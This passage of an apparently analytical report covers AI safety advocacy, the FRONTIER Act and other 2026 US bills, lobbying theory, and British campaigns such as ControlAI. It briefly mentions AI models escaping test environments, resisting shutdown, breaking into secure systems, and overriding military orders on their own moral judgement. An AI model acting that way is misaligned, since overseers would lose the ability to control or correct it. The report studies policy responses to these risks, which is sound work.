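Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June 2026, with the support of four colleagues, and said they wanted comments before formally introducing a bill. Trahan asked to hear from workers, researchers and the public. Representative Scott Peters, one of the four, added, "I really want to hear how the people affected feel about it" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The sponsors took comments by email, so outsiders mostly know only what groups chose to publish.

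Some groups wanted the sponsors to abandon the draft. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter from more than 130 organisations, including Common Cause and the service workers' union SEIU, according to its *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The letter acknowledged that transparency for large developers and funding for AI literacy were worthwhile, but argued that Congress could pass them separately. It called preemption the heart of the draft and the rest "wrapping". ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

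Bullock opposed the draft as written but wanted Congress to fix it and pass something similar. Besides narrower preemption, he asked for two changes. The draft protected employees from retaliation only if they reported a violation of federal law, and he wanted it to also protect people who reported serious dangers that were legal. He also wanted it to specify what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. Trahan's office had indicated that it might be willing to fix both problems.

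The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The table compares the Act with the relevant parts of the draft, using the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and the account in *Congress moves at tech pace* by Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, for three years | Duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |
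| Developers covered | Main safety duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Basic duties apply to anyone training a model with over 10^26 operations; heavier ones depend on revenue and AI spending |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a violation of federal law | No protection |
| Emergency power | None | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
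| Office in charge | A centre with $100 million a year authorised | A new under secretary, with no funding provided |

The narrower preemption is very close to what Bullock had asked for. According to the official summary, it targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws, while the bill preserves laws protecting minors and rules on how people use AI. Trahan's office says the sponsors narrowed it after seven weeks of feedback. Peters also credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with helping to produce a better bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

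These statements are much better evidence than an advocate's own claim of influence, though they call for some caution because members like to appear responsive. They also don't show whose comments mattered. Bullock's legal analysis and the letter from 130 groups both gave the sponsors a reason to narrow the clause, and companies were lobbying too. Semafor reported that OpenAI wanted Congress to build on existing state measures, including a relatively strong law in Illinois.

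Bullock had asked the sponsors to strengthen the whistleblower protections, but they disappeared from the bill instead. Parshall, who thought the protections were the best part of the draft, pointed out that an employee could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel and then lose their job for it. The sponsors may have left the protections for another bill, since they had divided the draft among several committees. Either way, a promising conversation with an office did not lead to stronger protections in this bill.

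Bullock's concern about audits was partly addressed. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. But this applies only to auditors of the largest developers, roughly five companies, and the official summary mentions no duty to act on less serious findings.

The bill's emergency power may be a response more to events in June than to comments. That month the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering its Fable 5 model to foreign nationals, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock criticised the lack of proper legal process. Under the bill, an emergency order would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new grounds, and the company could demand a hearing.

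Parshall's experience shows how easily an advocate could claim too much. He had complained that a company with plenty of money but no revenue could train a powerful model without owing anything under the draft. The bill fixed this, but he had published his complaint only two days earlier, almost certainly too late to have caused the change. Others may have raised the problem with the sponsors before he did. He doesn't claim credit, but he concludes that the sponsors "read what comes in".

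Advocates responded to the new text with further requests. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some of the revisions but objected to the loss of the three-year limit and to preemption beginning immediately, while the market for independent auditors would take years to develop. AVERI similarly wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Parshall was preparing comments asking the sponsors to define "loss of control" so that it clearly included a model escaping from a test environment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicted that the bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office".

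The sponsors could still make such changes. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill was awaiting a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped to combine it with the other parts of the draft for a vote in December.

### Testifying in Canada

A committee can also ask an advocate to appear in person, as in the Canadian hearings. Besides the witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and FLI, Andrea names Connor Leahy and David Krueger, AI researchers who have also warned of extinction. The list is incomplete and comes from one of the witnesses, so it does not reliably show the balance of opinion the committee heard.

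A hearing, unlike a handout, lets members question a witness in front of people who disagree and quote the answers later. If Andrea is right that ControlAI helped bring about the hearings, the group helped create the request it then answered. Andrea reports no bill or official recommendation that changed as a result. Canada's previous attempt at a general AI law had lapsed in January 2025, so any effect would probably have to come through future legislation.

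### Lobbying as a subsidy

Political scientists have long noticed that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a strange way to change minds or buy votes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mostly help their allies do more.

In Hall and Deardorff's theory, a legislator has limited time, staff and information to divide among many issues. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text or news about other members' positions reduces the resources the office needs to make progress on one issue. The office can then do more about that issue, even though the legislator's opinions stay the same. Hall and Deardorff compare the help to a matching grant because it is useful only if the legislator also puts in some effort.

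Suppose an amendment on AI would take a legislator's office 30 hours of staff time, and an advocate can do 20 of those hours of work (these numbers are invented). A member who thinks the amendment is worth 15 hours of staff time would not propose it without help, but will when it takes only ten. A member who thinks it is worth 40 hours would have proposed it anyway and can use the 20 saved hours for something else. A member who thinks it is worth five hours still won't propose it, and one who opposes it won't accept the help.

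This explains most of what offices wanted from CAIP. The edits and the proposals for the defence and spending bills saved work for offices that were already legislating. Telling an office what other groups think is also a subsidy, because the staffer would otherwise have to call each group. The requests for bill text in 2023 fit this explanation if the staffer's member already wanted to act. The other offices had no plans to work on AI, and may have asked for a draft just to find out whether Orpheus was serious.

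The theory is less helpful for explaining meetings with staffers who asked what a large language model is, because it assumes that legislators know what they want. Someone who has just heard that AI might escape human control may not have an opinion to subsidise. On a new subject, nobody knows who the allies are either, and an advocate may need dozens of meetings to find the few who will use the help. ControlAI's practice of writing to every legislator may therefore make sense even if lobbying only helps allies.

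Endorsements fit this pattern only partly, because writing a supportive quotation saves the sponsor almost no work. The quotation's value comes from the name attached to it, and its main audience is other members, who may still be undecided.

The subsidy theory also doesn't explain the campaign against preemption. ARI and the 130 groups did not make the sponsors' work easier, and the advertisements in Massachusetts made it politically riskier to keep the clause. Theories of lobbying as pressure or persuasion explain the campaign better. Bullock's article was both subsidy and persuasion, since he shared the sponsors' wish for a federal law and gave them free legal analysis, but argued that they should not pass the draft as it stood.

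If Hall and Deardorff are right, groups can affect legislation without changing anyone's mind, and those with more staff can do it more often. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law also provided policy work to members who liked its approach. A legislator who sincerely wants AI safety rules may agree with both OpenAI and ARI on many points, and is likely to make more progress on those for which someone has already done the work.

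## How legislators have responded

Advocates wrote most of the early accounts of how legislators react to warnings about AI. They had an interest in reporting success, and they met only people who had agreed to see them.

### What advocates saw in their meetings

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed roughly equal numbers of British parliamentarians from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. Most were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their staff knew slightly more, but few had followed the debate about its dangers. Several people, especially MPs and their staffers, found it refreshing to hear about the risks from someone other than a technology firm.

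Orpheus and hath report that most of the congressional staffers Orpheus met in 2023 had no firm opinion and were eager for someone to explain AI to them. Orpheus had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Still, only about 10% of the offices were considering introducing a bill or playing a core part in someone else's, and Orpheus gained only about four strong, well-placed allies. Orpheus also wondered how long staffers would stay open-minded, and whether the parties would eventually take opposite sides.

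By September 2026, some advocates no longer had to seek out legislators. Nate Soares of MIRI told a journalist that he had arranged to meet one representative in Washington, but about six members came and asked questions such as how much time was left. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* and adds that Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction after reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Soares and Mowshowitz both sympathize with the advocates' cause, but Casar did later co-write a bill to ban superintelligence.

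### What legislators and their staff say themselves

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Anthropic had recently announced that it was restricting its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members that he didn't think AI was going to kill them, but that he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

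Of the eight members the article quotes or describes, only Crane asked so directly about destruction. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress ignored AI's effects on people's lives. Others worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornography, or energy use. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might block lethal military action it judged immoral. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared AI in factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

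An advocate told only that members of both parties had expressed fears about AI could easily overestimate how many feared losing control of it. McGuire's concern is closest to Crane's because he also described a machine that disobeys people, but someone who shared McGuire's concern might want a more obedient weapon rather than a slower industry.

British ministers have been more guarded. In the Lords debates of early 2026, they acknowledged that superintelligence might arrive but did not promise a law or a moratorium.

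A survey by the advisory firm Penta Group gives a broader picture, though of a slightly different subject, policymakers' own use of AI. It covered 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that six in ten say they use AI at least once a day, mostly for background research (42%) and for writing and editing (40%). The share who say AI informs their perspective on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%, about the same as the shares who cite experts and web searches.

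So the staffer who thought ChatGPT was good only for recipes is probably less typical now. But someone can use a chatbot every day without learning how developers train it, and may come to see it as just another office tool. Some staffers may also check an advocate's claims by asking a chatbot that an AI company trained. The Penta figures do not separate Congress from the agencies, and experience within Congress still varies. A trainer interviewed in AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* found some congressional staff very comfortable with AI and others who had never used it. Congress could hire more technical experts, but Kevin Kosar told Transformer that it doesn't seem to want to.

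Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. They report in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, though a majority supported government oversight. Local officials don't vote on federal law, but some will later run for Congress.

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) surveyed senior congressional staffers and found that they systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information misjudged them more. The study was not about AI, but it suggests that an office that hears mostly from technology firms may underestimate how worried its voters are. It also gives advocates a good reason to bring polls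 and constituents to meetings.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That month the data analyst David Shor found that 64% of voters considered it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet in Shor's figures, as thezvi reproduces them, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance, about level with crime. A staffer could therefore be right that voters cared more about other issues and still underestimate how many were worried about AI.

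### Whether party predicts the response

Orpheus found no trait that predicted which staffers would be sympathetic, though with only about four strong allies, a pattern would have been hard to see. García Martínez thought a British parliamentarian's background usually affected a meeting more than party did. In the US, party seems to matter more, at least for what members say in public about regulation.

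In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, a journalist at the news site NOTUS classified the views on AI of 256 members of Congress, slightly less than half the total, using their public statements and the bills they had sponsored. *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* lists nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and fewer than 15% as critical. It lists nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical and fewer than 15% as positive. (The article's party totals add up to 255.) The journalist acknowledges that the method was subjective.

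She emailed every member to check her judgement. She had first labelled about a dozen more Democrats as critical, but their communications staff quickly told her that the label was too simple. One was Min, who had warned in April of a revolution. She moved him to the mixed group after he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive rather than mixed.

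In 2024, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on the House AI task force agreed on 85 recommendations. They have not necessarily changed their minds since. Many recommendations are easy to support until someone writes them into a bill. But Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of the bipartisanship had "ground to a halt", and he partly blamed President Trump's hands-off approach.

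A member can also be critical of AI because of jobs, electricity bills or children's chatbots without having a view on superintelligence. *What Washington Says About AGI* more directly examines the concerns advocates raise. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The study used one AI model to search for members' public statements and another to score how seriously the members took AGI and how concerned they were about extinction. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members.

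The article names 21 members who take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. The author found no clear party divide over AGI itself, but the parties differ on safety. By the article's descriptions, Sanders and nine of the Democrats are at least somewhat concerned about it, compared with at most four of the Republicans. Most of the other Republicans talk only about losing a race with China. The author calls the scores noisy, and a commenter who works in policy warned that politicians can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

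The same list offers some support for García Martínez's view. The author counts three people with technical backgrounds among the members most committed to AI safety. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning. But all three are Democrats, so these examples can't show whether background matters more than party.

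Legislators in both parties raise concerns about China. In Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, the Republican Blake Moore worries that members keep repeating that the US must win the race without explaining how. Advocates who treat China as a Republican objection will be unprepared when Democrats raise it.

Party may affect some decisions more than others. García Martínez was describing meetings in a campaign that asked members to sign a statement, not to vote for a particular law. Members of both US parties might listen equally politely but still follow their party when asked to support binding rules. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic local officials supported regulation more consistently than Republican ones. But the gap is not fixed, since Republican support rose to a majority between 2022 and 2023.

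### Suspicion about who pays the advocates

Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (September 2026) described some Republicans in Congress who dismissed apocalyptic warnings about AI as a money grab, although they also distrusted the largest AI companies. The Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom". The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much AI safety work. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics considered the attack a distraction from the public's growing concern.

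The more specific accusation is that supposedly independent groups serve Anthropic. Crozier (2026) made this case in the conservative Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went further in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which alleges a premeditated effort to use the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown. It notes that Encode, which helped 1,300 AI company employees publish an open letter, has received money from FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

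Legislators can fairly ask about that funding. Much of the article's other evidence is weaker, such as one organiser's account on an effective altruism forum and another's donation to a political committee that Anthropic's money also reached. It shows that people in a small field know one another and share donors, which would be true whether or not they had coordinated a campaign. It also doesn't cast doubt on the break-in, which OpenAI itself disclosed.

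The part of the charge about wealthy backers is largely accurate for some groups. ARI's donors include Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. ARI replies that it takes no money from for-profit corporations. But its president, Brad Carson, also co-founded the political group Public First, which has received money from Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei. Even if ARI's statement is true, a legislator may still wonder how separate the two efforts are.

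It is harder to show that the groups serve the companies. ControlAI and PauseAI want to stop work that the leading companies are doing, so it would be odd for Anthropic to pay for either campaign. The suspicion is more plausible for groups that want rules Anthropic could accept. Encode, for example, sponsored SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. But a company and a charity may support the same bill because both think it is good, so their agreement alone doesn't show that one influences the other.

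thezvi offers another reply, which is a commentator's and not the groups' own. If the companies were spreading fear for profit, he argues, they would not discourage their own employees from talking about extinction, and the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign first. This is a good argument against the idea that the warnings are a coordinated marketing exercise. It doesn't rule out that some companies would benefit from the resulting rules.

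The sceptics do not all agree with one another, either. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* This conflicts with the complaint that companies are asking for rules to grab money, unless the rules would ruin some companies and enrich others.

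Opponents of strict rules have wealthy donors too. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly delay AI development. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave $50 million. OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules at the time, and the company said the Brockmans donated personally. A legislator who discounts advice backed by technology money would have to discount much of what both sides say.

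### Congress after the Hugging Face break-in

In 2024 Ted Lieu wanted to see a specific threat before legislating. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, he and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In a press release quoted by The Stanford Review, Lieu said the danger was "no longer theoretical". The break-in gave him a concrete example, but he had probably started on the bill earlier, since few offices could draft one in two days.

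Other members soon had their own proposals. The table lists the main ones, as described by WLRN, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Requires audits and incident reports; lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model |
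| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Makes developers keep a way to shut down advanced systems; lets the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown |
| Testing bill | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Has the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks, including loss of control |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Gottheimer (D) and Lawler (R) | Has a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
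| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I) and Rep. Casar (D) | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists |

The first four have backers from both parties and would let companies keep developing more powerful AI, at least until something went wrong. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to what ControlAI and PauseAI want. How much it would ban depends on its definition. In a summary quoted by WLRN, the definition covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or dominate people. Crowell & Moring lists criteria that include speeding up AI research, getting into secure systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Some 2026 systems can arguably do the first two already, so the scope of the ban depends heavily on whether a system has to meet one criterion or several.

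Republican leaders saw no need to hurry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and two days later he said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China (Roll Call). Trump called the danger a "hoax". In any case, the House was about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections.

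Some Republican senators disagreed with Trump but not necessarily with Johnson. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley wanted mandatory testing, and that he and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of these bills to advance.

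The Senate's majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating another bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks. Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

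That same day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. His bill would create an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report serious threats to national security within 72 hours. Warner said every member he had talked to agreed that Congress needed to act.

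Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, but objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He also wanted federal law to deal with the patchwork of state rules (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). Both senators may have been sincere, since legislators can agree that the danger is real and that Congress should act, and still block each other's bills.

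Johnson spent part of the day at the White House, where technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls. He promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. The agreement left open the possibility of Congress later turning its steps into law.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 as of 1 December and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats'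 success in key races to opposition to data centres.

Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that it spent its money better. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, but he lost his primary after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

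Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was one of the winning candidates Public First backed. Advocates who worked with him in California will now have an ally in the House who knows the arguments over audits and penalties. Another new member, Manny Rutinel, helped design Colorado's AI law. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and includes Beyer and Moran among its leaders. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

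Democrats have not settled who should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee, a temporary committee on AI, because of "a perception that we haven't done anything". Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", but hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the new Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own authority. The outcome will decide which members and counsels advocates most need to meet.

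Bills that have not passed by early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which is close to what the September coalition letter demanded. It would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The changes may win the support of safety groups, but Obernolte, the bill's most important Republican, had not agreed to them, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

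In early December, AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law. Sanders wanted the government to treat AI development as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable had started a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. Nat Purser of AVERI, which wants compulsory audits, was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier.

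Democrats can hold hearings and set the agenda without Republican help, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than they have. To override a Trump veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March. As AP describes it, that framework covers children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI, but not loss of control.

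## Whether meetings change what legislators do

By the end of 2026, advocates had been briefing congressional offices for more than three years, and ControlAI had been briefing British legislators for about two. Members of both legislatures had proposed bills on losing control of AI, but neither legislature had passed one.

Whether the meetings worked depends on what counts as a result. Briefings, emails and events are a group's own activity, which it can increase by working harder. A signature, speech, amendment or co-sponsorship is a commitment, because the legislator must act publicly. A law changes what AI companies must do.

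Advocacy groups publish the most about their own activity. Andrea reported in March 2026 that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices, and that its work had led to 18 media articles by the end of January. There is also good evidence that legislators have made commitments, at least in Britain, where 125 had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026 and 12 MPs had backed the amendment NC12. But the amendment failed without a vote, and the campaign has not led to any British law.

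California's SB 53 is the clearest case of advocates getting a law passed. Official documents name the groups that sponsored it, and those groups did much more than hold briefings. But the governor's experts had recommended much of its content and Anthropic endorsed it, so it might have passed without the sponsors.

### ControlAI and eight other British campaigns

A total of 125 signatures in 16 months is hard to judge without a comparison. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen to cover a range of methods, sizes and political circumstances. For each campaign, they estimated how many people it had recruited, how long that took and how many staff worked on it. They also rated how much it asked of its supporters and how new its issue was.

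Some of the eight are poor comparisons. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters, not legislators. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited 1,152 local councillors in two months through an online form. Results UK, a development charity, counted more than 375 parliamentarians in the cross-party groups it supports, but it had 40 years to reach that number.

Three campaigns more closely resemble ControlAI's. The People's Pledge asked MPs in 2011 to support a referendum on leaving the European Union. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, called for a law to cut carbon emissions. Zero Hour has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020.

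lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI is among the fastest and most staff-efficient campaigns in the set. They add that it started with none of six advantages that the others had, though they name only five: founders with inside connections, existing relationships, public support, celebrity backers and an established organisation.

The researchers declared ties to ControlAI, which also supplied data for the comparison, and this is a reason to check their conclusion. The signature count is the least worrying figure, because ControlAI asks supporters of its *Campaign Statement* to let it display their names and faces. The researchers' ratings and staffing estimates depend much more on judgement.

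The table shows rates recalculated from their figures. The last column is the yearly rate divided by the number of full-time staff working on parliamentary advocacy, which they estimate at about three for ControlAI, three to five for the People's Pledge, 10 to 20 for the Big Ask and one or two for Zero Hour.

| Campaign and who it counts | Signatures | Months | Per month | Per advocacy worker per year |
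|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all UK legislatures | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 | 5.8 | 23 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | 12 |
| People's Pledge, MPs | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask, MPs | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 6–12 |
| Zero Hour, MPs and peers | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 22–45 |

The People's Pledge recruited MPs about two and a half times as fast as ControlAI. ControlAI is slightly ahead when its total includes members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures, but the People's Pledge counted only MPs. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs, or 2.9 a month, the same rate as ControlAI.

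The Big Ask was already the fastest of the four when measured over 42 months, the time from its launch to the Climate Change Act receiving Royal Assent in November 2008. But that period is too long for its signatures. The 412 MPs signed an Early Day Motion, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in November 2006, so they must have signed within about 18 months, at a rate of nearly 23 a month.

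### Staff, novelty and the cost of signing

ControlAI's efficiency looks less exceptional given the uncertainty about staffing. ControlAI recruited 31 legislators per worker each year, while Zero Hour recruited 45 if it had one person working on Parliament, or 22 if it had two. These estimates are too rough to show which campaign used its staff better.

The number of signatures per employee also depends on which staff are counted. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees, and some of those who didn't brief legislators ran the website, mailing list and press work that supported the campaign. If all employees are counted, ControlAI gained about 6 to 10 signatures per employee per year, compared with roughly 15 to 22 for the People's Pledge, which had four to six staff. This comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, because some of its employees were working on other countries.

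The strongest argument in ControlAI's favour is that its subject was new, so it had to explain what superintelligence was before it could ask anyone to worry about it. By contrast, Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour started. The People's Pledge had a YouGov poll showing 61% support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

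But a new subject also has advantages. No British party had an established position against warning about superintelligence, so members could sign ControlAI's statement without rebelling. Supporters of an EU referendum were asking for something that party leaders opposed, and in October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions to vote for one. Even so, lgonza and the co-author rate the People's Pledge as a moderate request and ControlAI's as a high one. This seems doubtful, since ControlAI's statement asks the government to keep a promise from Labour's manifesto.

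Signing an Early Day Motion is a smaller commitment than promising to vote for a bill. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* describes these motions as an internal petition service for MPs, because the Commons rarely debates them. The Big Ask's 412 signatures are therefore less impressive than 412 such promises would be. ControlAI's statement is also a kind of petition, though, and signing it doesn't commit a member to vote for anything.

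A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay defending ControlAI's approach, compared ControlAI's support among MPs with support for a motion of this kind. By the commenter's count, 35 of ControlAI's 112 supporters at the time were MPs. A February 2026 motion calling for restrictions on children's use of AI chatbots had 33 MPs' signatures. The commenter concluded that a fair number of MPs dislike AI and that getting 35 of them to sign something critical of it isn't very hard.

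The commenter also searched online for what five of the MPs had said about AI. One, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the search found either nothing or only remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images or the climate impact of data centres. The sample is tiny, and a search can miss a question in committee or a private letter to a minister. But the result is consistent with ControlAI's finding that fewer than a fifth of its supporters had made a public declaration about extinction or superintelligence.

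ControlAI's side replied that the essay was meant to rebut experts who had said politicians could not hear about extinction risk at all, not to serve as an impact report. In their view, the signatures proved those experts wrong. That claim is reasonable, and much narrower than saying the campaign is better than other work on AI safety.

lgonza and the co-author point out that the Big Ask took 18 months to get its bill into the Queen's Speech, where the government announces the laws it plans to introduce, while ControlAI got 125 signatures in 16. These are different achievements. After 18 months the Big Ask had a promise of government legislation, which became law two years later. ControlAI had an amendment that the government had not accepted.

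The campaigns that achieved the most also had public movements behind them. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and more than 100 organisations joined its coalition. The People's Pledge contributed to the EU referendum, though many others had also campaigned for one. The two writers acknowledge that direct briefings may be a good way to recruit the first supporters but not the best way to change the law.

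Advocacy groups can also lose supporters at elections. The Conservative Environment Network had over 130 MPs at its peak but only 49 after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024. ControlAI has supporters in several parties, which gives it some protection, but it will still have to replace those who retire or lose their seats.

### What CAIP achieved before it closed

When the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in 2023, it said it wanted to use the current momentum to pass meaningful legislation and build a coalition for the future. It began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and most of them left soon after it hired its first professionals.

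CAIP was very productive, measured by activity. In just under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff, it held 406 congressional meetings, or roughly 18 a month, compared with ControlAI's ten a month in the UK. It also published 14 research papers and 122 blog posts, and was quoted in 46 news items.

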